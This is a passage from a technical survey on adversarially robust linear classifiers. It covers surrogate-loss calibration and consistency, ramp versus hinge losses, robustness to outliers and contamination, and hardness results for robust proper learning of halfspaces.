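The smaller gains over regularized training suggest that an ordinary norm penalty already provides much of the benefit. The averages leave out the data sets where the rule predicted little improvement. The robust methods also had an advantage in tuning, because they reduce to unregularized training when both budgets are zero, so validation could select robustness only where it seemed to help.

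With a small or noisy sample, the classifier that fits the training data best may be far from the one with the lowest average error. A moderate budget can then improve accuracy by limiting overfitting, even if a larger budget would reduce accuracy. These gains are consistent with the conflict between average and robust error, which arises even when the learner knows the data distribution exactly.

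## Whether minimizing a surrogate minimizes robust error

Even with unlimited data, the classifier that minimizes a shifted or penalized surrogate loss does not always have the lowest robust error. Calibration and consistency describe when minimizing a surrogate also minimizes the error of interest. Common convex losses have both properties for average error if the learner can use any function as its score, but in general they have neither for robust error over linear classifiers.

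### Calibration and consistency

Both properties compare a surrogate loss φ with a target, which can be average error or robust error. The surrogate risk of a classifier is its expected surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent for a class of classifiers if, for every data distribution and every sequence of classifiers in the class,

surrogate risk → lowest surrogate risk in the class

implies

target error → lowest target error in the class.

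Calibration applies the same idea to a single input. Fix an input x and let p be the probability that its label is +1. If a classifier gives x the score s, its conditional surrogate risk is

pφ(s) + (1 − p)φ(−s).

The conditional target error is the probability that the classifier makes a target error at x when x is fixed and only its label is random. The surrogate is calibrated if, for every x, p and τ > 0, there is a τ′ > 0 such that any classifier in the class whose conditional surrogate risk is within τ′ of the lowest value at x has a conditional target error within τ of the lowest value at x. The classifiers that attain these lowest values may differ from one input to another.

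For average error, the two properties coincide when the learner can choose any measurable function (in practice, any function at all). The learner can then set the score at each input separately, so solving the problem at every input solves the whole problem. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a convex loss has these properties exactly when it is differentiable at margin zero and has a negative slope there. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses all meet this condition.

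The guarantee fails for linear classifiers because they can't set the score at each point separately. Suppose that 99% of the data lie at x = 1 with label +1 and 1% lie at x = 1,000 with label −1, and that the learner must use a score wx with no offset. Any positive w has an average error of 1%. But the distant point dominates the average hinge loss, which is 1 + 9.01w for small positive w and reaches its minimum, 0.991, at w = −0.001. That classifier has an average error of 99%. Le and colleagues cite a general result from 2012 by Ben-David and colleagues, which shows that the linear classifier that minimizes a convex surrogate can have an average error arbitrarily close to 100% while another linear classifier has an error arbitrarily close to zero.

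### Evenly split labels

Robust error adds a difficulty even at a single input. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that no convex loss is calibrated for robust error over linear classifiers with b = 0 and ‖w‖₂ = 1, when inputs have length at most 1 and the Euclidean budget ε is below 1. In this setting, a point counts as a robust error when its margin is at most ε.

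The argument needs only an input whose label is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If the score s at this input is larger than ε in absolute value, the classifier is robustly right for one of the two labels, so its conditional robust error is 50%. If s lies between −ε and ε, the adversary can cause an error whichever label occurs, and the conditional robust error is 100%. A good surrogate must therefore charge more for scores near zero. But for any convex loss,

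½[φ(s) + φ(−s)] ≥ φ(0),

so a score of zero always attains the lowest surrogate risk. The table gives the conditional risks at such an input for ε = 0.1.

| Score | Robust error | Logistic | Hinge | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.72 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.81 | 1 | 0.5 |

At this input, the expected logistic loss is lowest at the most vulnerable score, and the expected hinge loss is the same for all scores from −1 to 1. Neither is a problem for average error, because every score at this input has the same conditional error.

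Shifting the loss by ε, as robust training does, doesn't help, because a shifted convex loss is still convex. Letting the length of w vary doesn't help either. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) proved in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* that the worst-case version of a convex, nonincreasing loss is not calibrated for any class that contains the zero function and can robustly give each input either label. For linear classifiers with an offset, the zero function is w = 0 and b = 0. At an input where both labels are equally likely, it has the lowest possible worst-case loss, φ(0), but a robust error of 100%.

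The ramp loss does charge more for scores near zero. Bao and colleagues proved that a continuous, bounded, nonincreasing loss that meets a further technical condition is calibrated for robust error exactly when

φ(ε) + φ(−ε) > φ(s) + φ(−s) for every s with ε < s ≤ 1.

For the ramp loss, the sum is 2 − s, which falls as s grows, so the condition holds. The condition fails for a ramp that falls from 1 to 0 between margins −1 and 1, because the sum is 1 at every score.

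Bao and colleagues drew two Gaussian classes in the plane, switched the labels of some points near the midline, and found the best linear classifier under each of two losses. The share of points within 0.1 of the boundary was 1.2% with a shifted ramp loss and 10.4% with a shifted hinge loss, although the hinge classifier had the lower average error. They also trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten 0s from each of the other nine digits. Averaged over the nine tasks, the robust error at a budget of 0.1 was 10.3% for the ramp loss, 11.4% for the hinge loss and 28.6% for the logistic loss. The hinge loss did nearly as well as the ramp loss despite not being calibrated, which fits its indifference in the table.

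These results come from a corrigendum that replaces the paper's published version. The original defined calibration incorrectly, taking the lowest conditional risk as a minimum over all inputs as well as all classifiers. With the correct definition, the impossibility theorem still holds, but fewer shifts make the ramp loss calibrated. The corrigendum also withdraws the original claim that calibration implies consistency.

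### Calibrated losses that are not consistent

Awasthi and colleagues had disproved that claim. In one of their examples, the inputs are spread evenly around the unit circle and the budget is √2/2, about 0.71. Every input in the right half has label +1, and every input in the lower left quadrant has label −1. In the upper left quadrant, the label is −1 with probability 75% and +1 otherwise.

With this budget and ‖w‖₂ = 1, a classifier can be robustly correct only on inputs within 45 degrees of w or −w. The best w points at 45 degrees, into the upper right quadrant. The two arcs then cover the upper right and lower left quadrants, where the labels are certain, and the robust error is exactly 50%.

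Minimizing the hinge loss gives a different direction. No margin exceeds 1 here, so the hinge loss is 1 minus the margin, and minimizing it means maximizing the average of y w·x. The solution points along the average of yx, in the direction (7, 1), about 8 degrees above the horizontal. The arc around −w now extends 37 degrees into the quadrant with noisy labels, and the robust error rises to 52.6%. Awasthi and colleagues obtained nearly the same direction with the logistic loss, which is not calibrated, and with ramp and sigmoid losses, which are calibrated.

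An excess of 2.6 percentage points is modest, but more data would not remove it. They also proved that no continuous loss of the margin, convex or not, is consistent for robust error over linear classifiers with ‖w‖₂ = 1. For the proof, they constructed a distribution on the unit disk by labeling points with a linear rule and then flipping the labels with probabilities that differ between regions. The linear rule still has the lowest robust error, but the surrogate's minimizer is far from that rule.

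Calibration doesn't help because its benchmark is an error rate that no single linear classifier can reach. In the circle example, if the learner could pick a different linear classifier for each input, it could point w toward or away from that input. The score would then be ±1, which is outside the budget, so the only errors would come from the noisy labels, and the robust error would be ¼ · ¼ = 6.25%. A single linear classifier can't do better than 50%. Calibration links the surrogate to the robust error near 6.25%, but the learner has to choose among classifiers whose robust error is near 50%.

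The positive result of Awasthi and colleagues assumes this discrepancy away. They prove that a calibrated loss is consistent for a given distribution if two conditions hold:

- some classifier in the class has zero robust error;
- some classifier in the class attains the lowest surrogate risk that any function can attain.

A second example shows why the first condition is not enough. The points with label +1 lie on a vertical segment at x₁ = 0.109, from x₂ = 0 to the unit circle, and the points with label −1 are their mirror images through the origin. With a budget of 0.1, the classifier w = (1, 0) has no robust errors, because every point is 0.109 from its boundary. But the hinge, logistic, sigmoid and ordinary ramp losses are lower at larger margins, and tilting w toward the vertical increases the margins of points far from the horizontal axis. The minimizers of these losses point about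 77 degrees away from the best direction and have robust errors between 7% and 8%. Only a much steeper ramp, which reaches zero at a margin between 0.1 and 0.109, satisfies both conditions, and its minimizer had no robust errors.

The fixed length of w partly causes this failure. If the length can vary, the shifted hinge loss reaches zero here at w = (112, 0), since 112 · (0.109 − 0.1) is just above 1. The shifted hinge loss is never smaller than the robust zero-one loss, so any sequence of classifiers that brings its average to zero also brings the robust error to zero. The same reasoning applies to every distribution on which some linear classifier has no robust errors, but convex losses fail when errors are unavoidable.

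### Conditions that rescue convex losses

Calibration fails because of evenly split labels, so one remedy is to assume that they don't occur. Bounded label noise, also called Massart's condition, means that |2p − 1| ≥ ξ at every input for some fixed ξ > 0. The corrigendum proves that when ‖w‖₂ = 1, the hinge loss is calibrated for robust error under this condition for any ξ > 0, with or without a shift. Its conditional risk is 1 − (2p − 1)s plus any shift, so the best score is always the most extreme one available.

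The logistic loss requires a stronger condition. Its conditional risk is lowest at the score ln(p/(1 − p)), whose absolute value must exceed ε, so ξ must be greater than tanh(ε/2). For ε = 0.1, the more likely label must have a probability above 52.5% at every input.

Bounded noise restores calibration but not consistency. In the circle example, p is 0, 1 or ¼, so |2p − 1| is at least ½ everywhere, which is greater than tanh(ε/2) = 0.34. The hinge and logistic losses are therefore calibrated under this noise condition, but minimizing either one still gives the wrong classifier.

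Stronger guarantees are possible when the learner can use any function as its score. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) summarizes earlier work showing that a loss φ is then consistent for robust error under every distribution exactly when ½[φ(s) + φ(−s)] is below φ(0) for some s. The ramp loss meets this condition, but no convex loss can.

The standard counterexample for convex losses is rather artificial, though. Both classes are equally common and uniform on the same ball of radius ε. The function f_n equals 1/n everywhere except at the center, where it equals −1/n. Every point is within ε of the center, so the adversary can always force a wrong prediction, and the robust error is 100%. Always predicting the same class would give 50%. Yet as n grows, the worst-case surrogate risk of f_n approaches φ(0), which is the lowest possible value.

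For distributions with a density, a convex loss that is consistent for average error is also consistent for robust error exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust error is unique, apart from differences that don't matter. Equivalently, some optimal attack leaves zero probability on inputs where both classes are equally likely. Two Gaussian classes with the same variance in every direction satisfy this condition if the Euclidean budget is less than half the distance between their means. If the budget is exactly half that distance and the classes are equally common, the adversary can make them coincide, so that every input is equally likely to come from either class.

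Linear classifiers require a separate argument. Dobriban and colleagues identified broad settings in which convex surrogates and robust error have the same minimizers. In the Gaussian model with means ±μ and variance 1, for example, the direction of w with the lowest robust error at a given length maximizes w·μ − ε‖w‖_*, the mean worst-case margin without the offset. The variance of that margin doesn't depend on the direction, so the same direction also minimizes the average of any loss that never rises with the margin.

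If the classes are equally common, the surrogate risk is a convex function of the offset b with the same value at b and −b, so b = 0 minimizes it, as it does robust error. Any of the shifted convex losses then gives the right classifier, provided that its minimizer isn't w = 0.

When the classes are unequal in size, the choice of loss matters. Under a Euclidean budget, the shifted logistic loss is the ordinary logistic loss on data whose class means the adversary has moved to ±(‖μ‖₂ − ε) along the direction of μ. The function that minimizes the logistic loss is the log-odds of the label, which is linear for these moved data. The minimizer therefore has weights of length 2(‖μ‖₂ − ε) and offset b = ln(π/(1 − π)), where π is the share of label +1. Dividing the offset by the length gives exactly the robust offset derived earlier.

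Minimizing the shifted hinge loss can fail to minimize robust error. In the earlier example with ‖μ‖₂ = 1, ε = 0.5 and label +1 on 20% of the inputs, the loss is minimized at w = 0 and b = −1. Its average there is 0.4, and every small change to w or b increases it. The resulting classifier always predicts −1 and has a robust error of 20%, whereas minimizing the shifted logistic loss attains the optimum of 18.6%. The failure comes from restricting the learner to linear scores, since the worst-case hinge loss is consistent for this distribution when the learner can use any function.

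The hinge loss needed the weaker assumption under bounded noise, but the logistic loss does better in these calculations, so neither is safer in general. The logistic loss works here because a linear score can represent the log-odds under attack, and a user could check this only for a specific model of the data.

### How fast the error falls

Consistency describes what happens as surrogate risk approaches its lowest value, but training stops before reaching that value. A surrogate risk bound limits how much excess error can remain, meaning error above the lowest value that any function attains. Frank proved such bounds for robust error, including for convex losses.

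The bounds are linear in three cases. If some function has zero robust error, the excess robust error is at most the excess worst-case surrogate risk divided by φ(0), so for the hinge loss it is at most the excess risk itself. The ramp loss has the same bound for every distribution. In the third case, an optimal attack produces data on which p is always at least α away from ½. For the hinge loss the bound is then

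excess robust error ≤ (1.31/α) × excess worst-case hinge risk.

Suppose inputs are uniform on two intervals with a gap of at least 2ε between them, and the label is +1 with probability 25% on one and 75% on the other. Then α = ¼ and the factor is 5.2, so an excess hinge risk of 0.01 guarantees a robust error at most 5.2 percentage points above the lowest possible.

The noise condition in the third case applies to the data after the attack and is harder to verify than bounded noise in the original data. Frank cites a distribution with bounded noise whose optimal robust classifier is not unique, and notes that it is an open question which data distributions guarantee the condition. When α can be arbitrarily small, as with overlapping Gaussian classes, a more complicated bound still applies if the robust classifier is unique. For the Gaussian classes, this bound gets worse as ε approaches half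 the distance between the means.

All of these bounds allow the learner to use any function. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, develops bounds for a restricted class H, called H-consistency bounds, in which excess means the amount above the lowest value within H. They contain a correction for each loss, the minimizability gap:

gap = lowest risk in H − average over x of the lowest conditional risk in H.

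In the circle example, the gap for robust error is 50% − 6.25% = 43.75 percentage points. The general bound has the form

excess target error + its gap ≤ f(excess surrogate risk + its gap),

where f is an increasing function that depends on the losses and the class. If the surrogate's gap is positive, the right-hand side need not approach the gap on the left as training progresses, so some excess error may remain. This is how a loss can have an H-consistency bound for robust error without being consistent.

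Zhong proves such bounds for the worst-case version of the ramp loss, over linear classifiers and over neural networks with one hidden layer. For the worst-case versions of convex losses and of the sigmoid loss, Zhong shows that no useful bound of this kind exists for most classes used in practice without assumptions about the distribution.

The smoothness of the loss also matters, even for average error. For smooth losses, the excess error can be as large as a constant times the square root of the excess surrogate risk. When the learner can use any function, an excess logistic risk of 0.005 allows an average error about 10 percentage points above the minimum, while the same excess hinge risk allows at most half a percentage point.

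### Ranking classifiers by surrogate risk

Consistency concerns classifiers close to the surrogate's minimum. It doesn't say that, of two arbitrary classifiers, the one with the lower surrogate risk has the lower error. Le and colleagues asked which losses do rank classifiers correctly when the adversary can choose any distribution in a Wasserstein ball with labels held fixed. They required the ranking by worst-case expected loss to match the ranking by worst-case error for every data set, every radius and every pair of scoring functions. Their answer is that the loss must be

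a × (zero-one loss) + b_y,

where a is positive and b_y is a constant that may depend on the label y. The result holds for balls of every order, including order ∞, where the worst-case error is the robust error.

Such a loss must assign the same value to all correct scores for a given label. The logistic and exponential losses keep falling as a correct score grows, and the hinge loss falls until the margin reaches 1, so none of them meets this condition.

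Worst-case surrogate risk can badly misrank scoring functions. For a family of losses that includes the hinge, logistic and exponential losses, and for every positive radius, Le and colleagues construct a data set and two scoring functions. The first has a worst-case error of zero and the second has a worst-case error as close to 100% as desired, yet the second has the lower worst-case surrogate risk.

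Even without an adversary, a classifier can have a lower surrogate loss than another but make more errors. Suppose one classifier gives all of 100 points a margin of 0.01. It makes no errors, and its average logistic loss is 0.688. Another gives 95 points a margin of zero, which counts as an error, and the other five a margin of 10. Its average loss is 0.658, because the five confident predictions add almost no loss.

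Le and colleagues allow arbitrary scoring functions, so their theorems don't directly show that linear classifiers have the same problem, but a small example does. The example has two equally weighted points on a line, at 10 with label +1 and at −10 with label −1. It sets b = 0 and uses a Wasserstein ball of order 1 with ε = 1, for which the worst-case expected hinge loss is the penalized hinge loss.

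| w | Hinge loss | Penalty ε\|w\| | Penalized hinge | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 10% |
| −0.01 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% |

The classifier with w = 2 labels both points correctly, and with its average budget the adversary can move only a tenth of the mass the distance of 10 to the boundary. The classifier with w = −0.01 labels both points incorrectly but has a lower penalized loss.

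Minimizing the penalized loss still works well here. The minimizer, w = 0.1, makes the same predictions as w = 2 and has the lowest worst-case error that any linear classifier can achieve on these data. A surrogate can therefore misrank two classifiers and yet have a good minimizer. The ranking goes wrong in this example only because w = 2 is longer than necessary. At the best length for each direction, positive weights reach a loss of 0.1, while negative weights can't get below 1. In the example with a distant point at 1,000, the wrong direction has the lower hinge loss even at the best lengths, so the minimizer itself is bad.

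A small surrogate risk can also be misleading only up to a point, because the hinge loss is never below the zero-one loss. A classifier with a worst-case error near 100% must have a worst-case hinge loss of nearly 1 or more, so by this measure it can rank above only classifiers whose loss is at least as high.

Misranking matters most when someone uses surrogate risk to choose among classifiers already trained, for example with different penalties or features. Le and colleagues found pairs of trained image classifiers in which, under their attacks, the classifier with the lower worst-case error had the higher cross-entropy, the version of the logistic loss for several classes. With linear classifiers, a user can compute the robust error and the worst-case error exactly on any held-out sample, so there is no need to compare surrogate risks.

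## Minimizing robust error directly

Because minimizing a convex surrogate can produce the wrong classifier, a learner may prefer to minimize the worst-case error itself. This objective is not convex, so a descent method may stop at a local minimum far from the best one. This rarely happens on simple synthetic data, but complexity theorists have strong evidence that no fast algorithm works for all data.

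### From worst-case error to the ramp loss

For a Wasserstein ball of order 1 with fixed labels, the worst-case error of a linear classifier (w₀, b₀) is the minimum over t > 0 of

εt + E[max(0, 1 − t·r)],

where r is the distance to misclassification. The learner has to choose w₀, b₀ and t together. Ho-Nguyen and Wright eliminate t by storing it in the length of the weight vector, which has no effect on predictions. They set

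w = t w₀/‖w₀‖_* and b = t b₀/‖w₀‖_*.

The dual norm of w is then t. Since r = max(0, y(w₀·x + b₀))/‖w₀‖_*, the product t·r equals max(0, m), where m = y(w·x + b) is the margin under the new weights. The expression inside the expectation becomes max(0, 1 − max(0, m)). This is the ramp loss of m. Therefore

lowest worst-case error = min over w, b of { ε‖w‖_* + E[ramp(m)] }.

The formula also covers classifiers that ignore their input. When w = 0 and b is 1 or −1, the classifier always predicts the same class, and the objective equals the share of examples in the other class.

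The adversary's reach now determines the best length of w. A margin of 1 corresponds to a distance of 1/‖w‖_*, and at the best length this distance equals the reach. In the earlier four-point example with ε = 0.1, the reach is 0.5, so the best length is 2.

### One badly mislabeled point

The penalized hinge loss has the same penalty as the ramp objective, ε‖w‖_*, and differs from it only at negative margins, where the hinge loss keeps rising and the ramp loss stays at 1. To see the effect of this difference, suppose nine points on a line lie at distance 1 from zero, on the side that matches their labels, and a tenth, mislabeled point lies 20 units from zero on the side opposite its label. Let b = 0 and ε = 0.1.

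| Classifier | Points misclassified | Penalized hinge | Penalized ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 1 of 10 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| w = −0.05 | 9 of 10 | 0.95 | 0.905 |

The hinge loss is lowest at w = −0.05, where the classifier matches only the mislabeled point's label. The ramp loss is lowest at w = 1, and moving the mislabeled point farther away would not change that.

The difference comes from the gradients. Under the hinge loss, every point with a margin below 1 contributes a gradient with magnitude equal to the length of x, so a mislabeled point far from the origin affects w most. Under the ramp loss, a point contributes to the gradient only while its margin is between 0 and 1.

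The cap also makes the ramp objective hard to minimize. At w = −0.05, small changes to w don't affect the capped losses of the nine misclassified points, and every small change raises the objective. A descent method that starts from a negative w therefore stops there, with a worst-case error of 90.5% instead of 20%.

### Experiments with the ramp loss

An integer programming solver can find the global minimum of the ramp objective, but only for fairly small samples. Ho-Nguyen and Wright instead smoothed the loss and used standard descent methods. They replaced the ramp by

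σ ln(1 + e^((1−m)/σ)) − σ ln(1 + e^(−m/σ)),

which approaches it as σ shrinks, and the penalty by ½ε̄‖w‖₂². A well-behaved local minimum w of the original problem is also a local minimum of the squared version with ε̄ = ε/‖w‖₂. They used σ = 0.05 and ε̄ = 0.1.

They drew inputs from three distributions centered at zero: a Gaussian with variance 10 in every direction, a Gaussian with variances between 1 and 10 along randomly oriented axes, and a Laplace distribution with covariance 10I. The sign of the first feature determined the label, so the data were separable. For each distribution and dimension, they generated ten data sets and ran the method from 20 random starting points on each. The table shows the smallest sample size, among 100, 200, 400 and so on, at which all 20 runs reached the same solution on all ten data sets.

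| Distribution | d = 5 | d = 10 | d = 20 | d = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, equal variances | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| Gaussian, unequal variances | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| Laplace | 1,600 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 12,800 |

The required sample grows roughly in proportion to the dimension. Agreement between 20 runs is evidence of a single minimum, not a proof.

A second experiment used ten features and 10,000 training points. They picked 10%, 20% or 30% of the points at random. For those with a positive first feature x₁, they changed the label to −1 and replaced x₁ with 2x₁ + 1, which moved the points farther to the wrong side. This altered about 5%, 10% or 15% of the sample. Over 20 repetitions, with 100,000 clean test points each, the hinge classifier's test error rose steeply with the share of altered points, while the ramp classifier's stayed much more stable. Over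 every fraction of the most vulnerable test points, the ramp classifier's average distance from misclassification was also at least as large as the hinge classifier's.

For the Gaussian with equal variances, we can calculate the size of the effect by solving the optimality conditions, assuming an unlimited sample and unsmoothed losses.

| Share of points altered | Hinge: error on clean data | Ramp: error on clean data |
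|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1% |
| 10% | 12% | 3% |
| 15% | 29% | 4% |

With 15% of the points altered, the hinge loss moves the boundary from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = 2.6, while the ramp loss moves it only to 0.3. The ramp loss still moves the boundary slightly because the alterations removed some of the positive points near it, so errors on the positive side add less to the total loss.

### A landscape with one minimum

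Ho-Nguyen and Wright also proved that the ramp objective, the expected ramp loss plus ½ε‖w‖₂², has no bad local minima if the input density is rotationally symmetric about the origin, the label is the sign of w⋆·x for some unit vector w⋆, and the offset is zero. The only stationary point other than w = 0 is then αw⋆ for a single α > 0. The origin is not a local minimum, because a small step along w⋆ lowers the objective.

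The proof starts from the gradient,

εw − E[yx, counting only points with 0 ≤ m ≤ 1].

The gradient vanishes only if the expected vector points along w. By symmetry, we can flip every point with label −1 through the origin and look only at points with w⋆·x ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ w·x ≤ 1, within the plane that contains w and w⋆. When w forms an acute angle with w⋆, part of this strip is a triangle next to the line through w. Together with its mirror image across that line, the triangle contributes a vector along w. The rest of the strip lies on one side of the line and moves the average off it. The gradient is therefore nonzero unless w points along w⋆, and simpler arguments cover the other angles.

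The length α satisfies εα = E[|w⋆·x| · 1{|w⋆·x| ≤ 1/α}]. Only one value of α solves this equation, because the left side increases with α while the right side does not. For Gaussian inputs with variance 10 and ε = 0.1, α is about 1.07.

The theorem assumes correct labels. To explain the mislabeling experiment, Ho-Nguyen and Wright add an informal argument for labels that flip with probability 1 − p, independently of x. The expected ramp loss is then p times the loss with labels from w⋆ plus 1 − p times the loss with labels from −w⋆, so w⋆ is the better direction if p > ½. The loss also has a stationary point along −w⋆, but in two or more dimensions this is only a saddle point, since rotating w toward w⋆ always lowers the loss. In one dimension w cannot rotate, so the ten-point example has a local minimum that is not global.

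This argument doesn't explain why the ramp loss did better than the hinge loss. With independent flips and symmetric inputs, the hinge loss also has its minimum along w⋆. The two losses gave different results in the experiment because all of the mislabeled points were on one side and far from the boundary.

### Guarding against shifts while ignoring outliers

Distributionally robust training conflicts with outlier removal because it prepares for distributions in which high losses are more common, and contaminated training points often have the highest losses. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) shows how this can defeat a method used in some earlier work. The method enlarges the set of candidate distributions to include those that result from deleting a fraction of the training data, in the hope that the clean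 distribution will be among them. But the adversary chooses what to delete. If nine points have a loss of 0.1 and an outlier has a loss of 21, deleting the outlier would lower the mean loss from 2.19 to 0.1, but the adversary deletes one of the nine instead, which raises it to 2.42.

Li and colleagues therefore treat contamination and distribution shift separately. Contamination affects a fraction η of the sample before training, while the shift moves the clean distribution by at most ε in Wasserstein distance after training. For the hinge and logistic losses, the shift adds only the penalty ε‖w‖_*, which does not depend on the data, so only the mean loss has to be protected from outliers.

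Their algorithm writes each convex loss as a maximum over linear functions. The update of w then depends on the sample only through weighted averages of the inputs, which the algorithm replaces with estimates that outliers cannot shift much. If the clean inputs have variance at most σ² in every direction, the resulting worst expected loss exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times σ‖w⋆‖₂√η, where w⋆ now denotes the optimal weights. The method runs in polynomial time and needs about d/η samples, up to logarithmic factors.

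This conflict affects the zero-one loss much less. In the formula for worst-case error, each point contributes between 0 and 1, whatever t is, so replacing a fraction η of the sample changes every classifier's worst-case error by at most η. The classifier that minimizes the ramp objective on the contaminated sample therefore has a worst-case error on the clean sample within 2η of the lowest possible. This guarantee doesn't depend on variances or the length of w, but it holds only if the learner finds the global minimum.

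### Robust learning as learning with a margin

How hard that is in the worst case is easiest to study with per-point budgets. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, start from the formula for robust error. With b = 0 and ‖w‖_* = 1, a classifier's robust error is

P[y w·x ≤ ε].

The problem no longer involves an adversary. The task is to find a linear classifier that gives as few points as possible a margin of ε or less, even if none gives every point a larger margin. Learning theorists had studied this task for two decades as agnostic learning with a margin, where "agnostic" means that the labels may be arbitrary. A learner is "proper" if it must return a linear classifier.

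Finding the exact optimum is intractable, so Diakonikolas and colleagues relax the goal. Let opt be the lowest robust error at budget ε, with inputs of size at most 1 in the norm that measures perturbations. The learner has to find a classifier with

robust error at budget (1 − ν)ε ≤ (1 + δ) opt + τ.

For example, if opt is 10% at budget 0.1 and ν = δ = 0.1, a robust error of 11% + τ at budget 0.09 is enough.

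Their algorithm uses an online learner, a method that updates w after each mistake. On data that some classifier separates with margin ε, such a method makes at most M mistakes. The algorithm keeps a list of points, initially empty, and repeats these steps:

- Train the online learner on the list to get w.
- Collect the sample points that w fails to classify correctly at the reduced budget.
- If there are none, return w. Otherwise, return w with probability ½, or add one of these points at random to the list.

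The algorithm can go wrong by adding a point that the best classifier also gets wrong. If w is not yet good enough, it fails on more than 1 + δ times as many points as the best classifier does, so a random choice avoids such points with probability at least δ/2. A run of choices that all avoid them must end within M + 1 rounds, because the online learner cannot make more than M mistakes. One attempt therefore succeeds with probability at least (δ/4)^(M+1), and the algorithm repeats this often enough to make success likely.

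For the ℓ2 norm, M is of order 1/(ν²ε²). For the ℓ∞ norm, it is larger by a factor of log d. With ν and δ fixed, the running times are

- ℓ2: 2^(O(1/ε²)) times a polynomial in d and 1/τ;
- ℓ∞: d^(O(1/ε²)) times a polynomial in 1/τ.

The extra logarithm moves the dimension into the base of the exponential. Neither method is practical when ε is small. Even with M = 10 and δ = 0.1, the bound requires about 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts.

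### Lower bounds and their assumptions

Under certain standard assumptions, these running times are close to the best possible for proper learners. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2019), in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin*, proved the ℓ2 bounds in the table, and the 2020 paper added the ℓ∞ bound.

| Norm | Error allowed | Running time ruled out | Assumption |
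|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | Any constant times opt, plus τ | 2^((1/ε)^c) · poly(d, 1/τ) for any c < 2 | Randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) |
| ℓ2 | opt + τ | f(1/ε) · poly(d, 1/τ) for any function f | W[1] is not in randomized FPT |
| ℓ2 | (1/ε)^c · opt + τ for some small c > 0 | poly(d, 1/τ, 1/ε) | NP ≠ RP and the Sliding Scale Conjecture |
| ℓ∞ | 1.5 · opt + τ, at a slightly smaller budget | f(1/ε) · d^(o(1/ε²)) · poly(1/τ) for any f | Randomized Gap-ETH |

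The ℓ2 results hold even if the learner only needs a low average error, as long as opt is still the lowest robust error. But they apply only to proper learners. Learners that may return other kinds of functions can reduce 2^(1/ε²) to about 2^(1/ε), though the known ones need a sample size exponential in 1/ε.

Diakonikolas and colleagues show this hardness by a reduction from the clique problem, which is to find k vertices of a graph that are all connected to one another. They use one feature per vertex and build labeled points that rule out choosing two unconnected vertices. If a clique exists, giving each of its vertices the weight 1/√k and all others zero satisfies every constraint with a margin of order 1/√k. A learner that was fast for small margins could therefore be used to find cliques quickly.

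The assumptions differ in strength:

- ETH holds that no algorithm can decide in 2^(o(n)) steps whether a 3SAT formula, a certain kind of logical formula with n variables, is satisfiable.
- Gap-ETH holds that this much time is not even enough to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses.
- The W[1] assumption rules out finding cliques of size k in time f(k) times a polynomial in the size of the graph.
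- NP ≠ RP means that randomized polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP.
- The Sliding Scale Conjecture holds that some constraint problems are NP-hard to approximate even within a factor that grows as a power of their size. Without it, NP ≠ RP still rules out a slightly smaller factor that grows without bound.

All of these except the Sliding Scale Conjecture would imply P ≠ NP, which is still open in late 2026, so none of the four has a proof. ETH and Gap-ETH could still be refuted, since a faster exponential algorithm for 3SAT would be compatible with P ≠ NP. A proof of the Sliding Scale Conjecture would not settle P versus NP, but a refutation would show that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, every nontrivial problem is NP-hard and the conjecture holds trivially.

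Even under these assumptions, the 2020 paper leaves open whether a learner could be much faster if it had to protect against only a tenth of the original budget, because the ℓ∞ bound requires a sufficiently small ν. For ℓ2, the perceptron, a classical online learner, achieves an error of order opt/ε in polynomial time. The 2019 paper also leaves open whether a polynomial-time learner can reach opt/√ε.

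### Separable data and random label noise

*Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for many kinds of perturbations, a linear classifier with no robust errors can be found in polynomial time if one exists. The weight vectors of such classifiers form a convex set. If a candidate w is outside this set, some training point with label y has a perturbed version z with y w·z ≤ 0, whereas y v·z > 0 for every error-free vector v. The point z thus defines a hyperplane that separates w from the solutions, and the ellipsoid method uses such hyperplanes to shrink its search region until it finds a solution. For norm balls, z is the worst perturbation, given by the formula for the worst-case margin. The set of perturbations need not be convex, because a linear classifier that is right on a set is also right on its convex hull.

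The running time of this method grows with the number of digits in the data. In 2020, Montasser and colleagues noted that avoiding this dependence, even without an adversary, would require a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which was then an open problem. Such an algorithm would also solve robust separation under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets, because those problems are linear programs, but it would not directly apply to ℓ2 budgets.

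Montasser and colleagues also handle labels that flip at random. They assume that some classifier has no robust errors on the true labels and that each label then flips with the same probability q < ½, independently of x. Their surrogate is convex. For weights with ‖w‖_* ≤ 1, it charges a margin m

- (1 − λ)(1 − m/ε) if m ≤ ε;
- λ(1 − m/ε) if m > ε,

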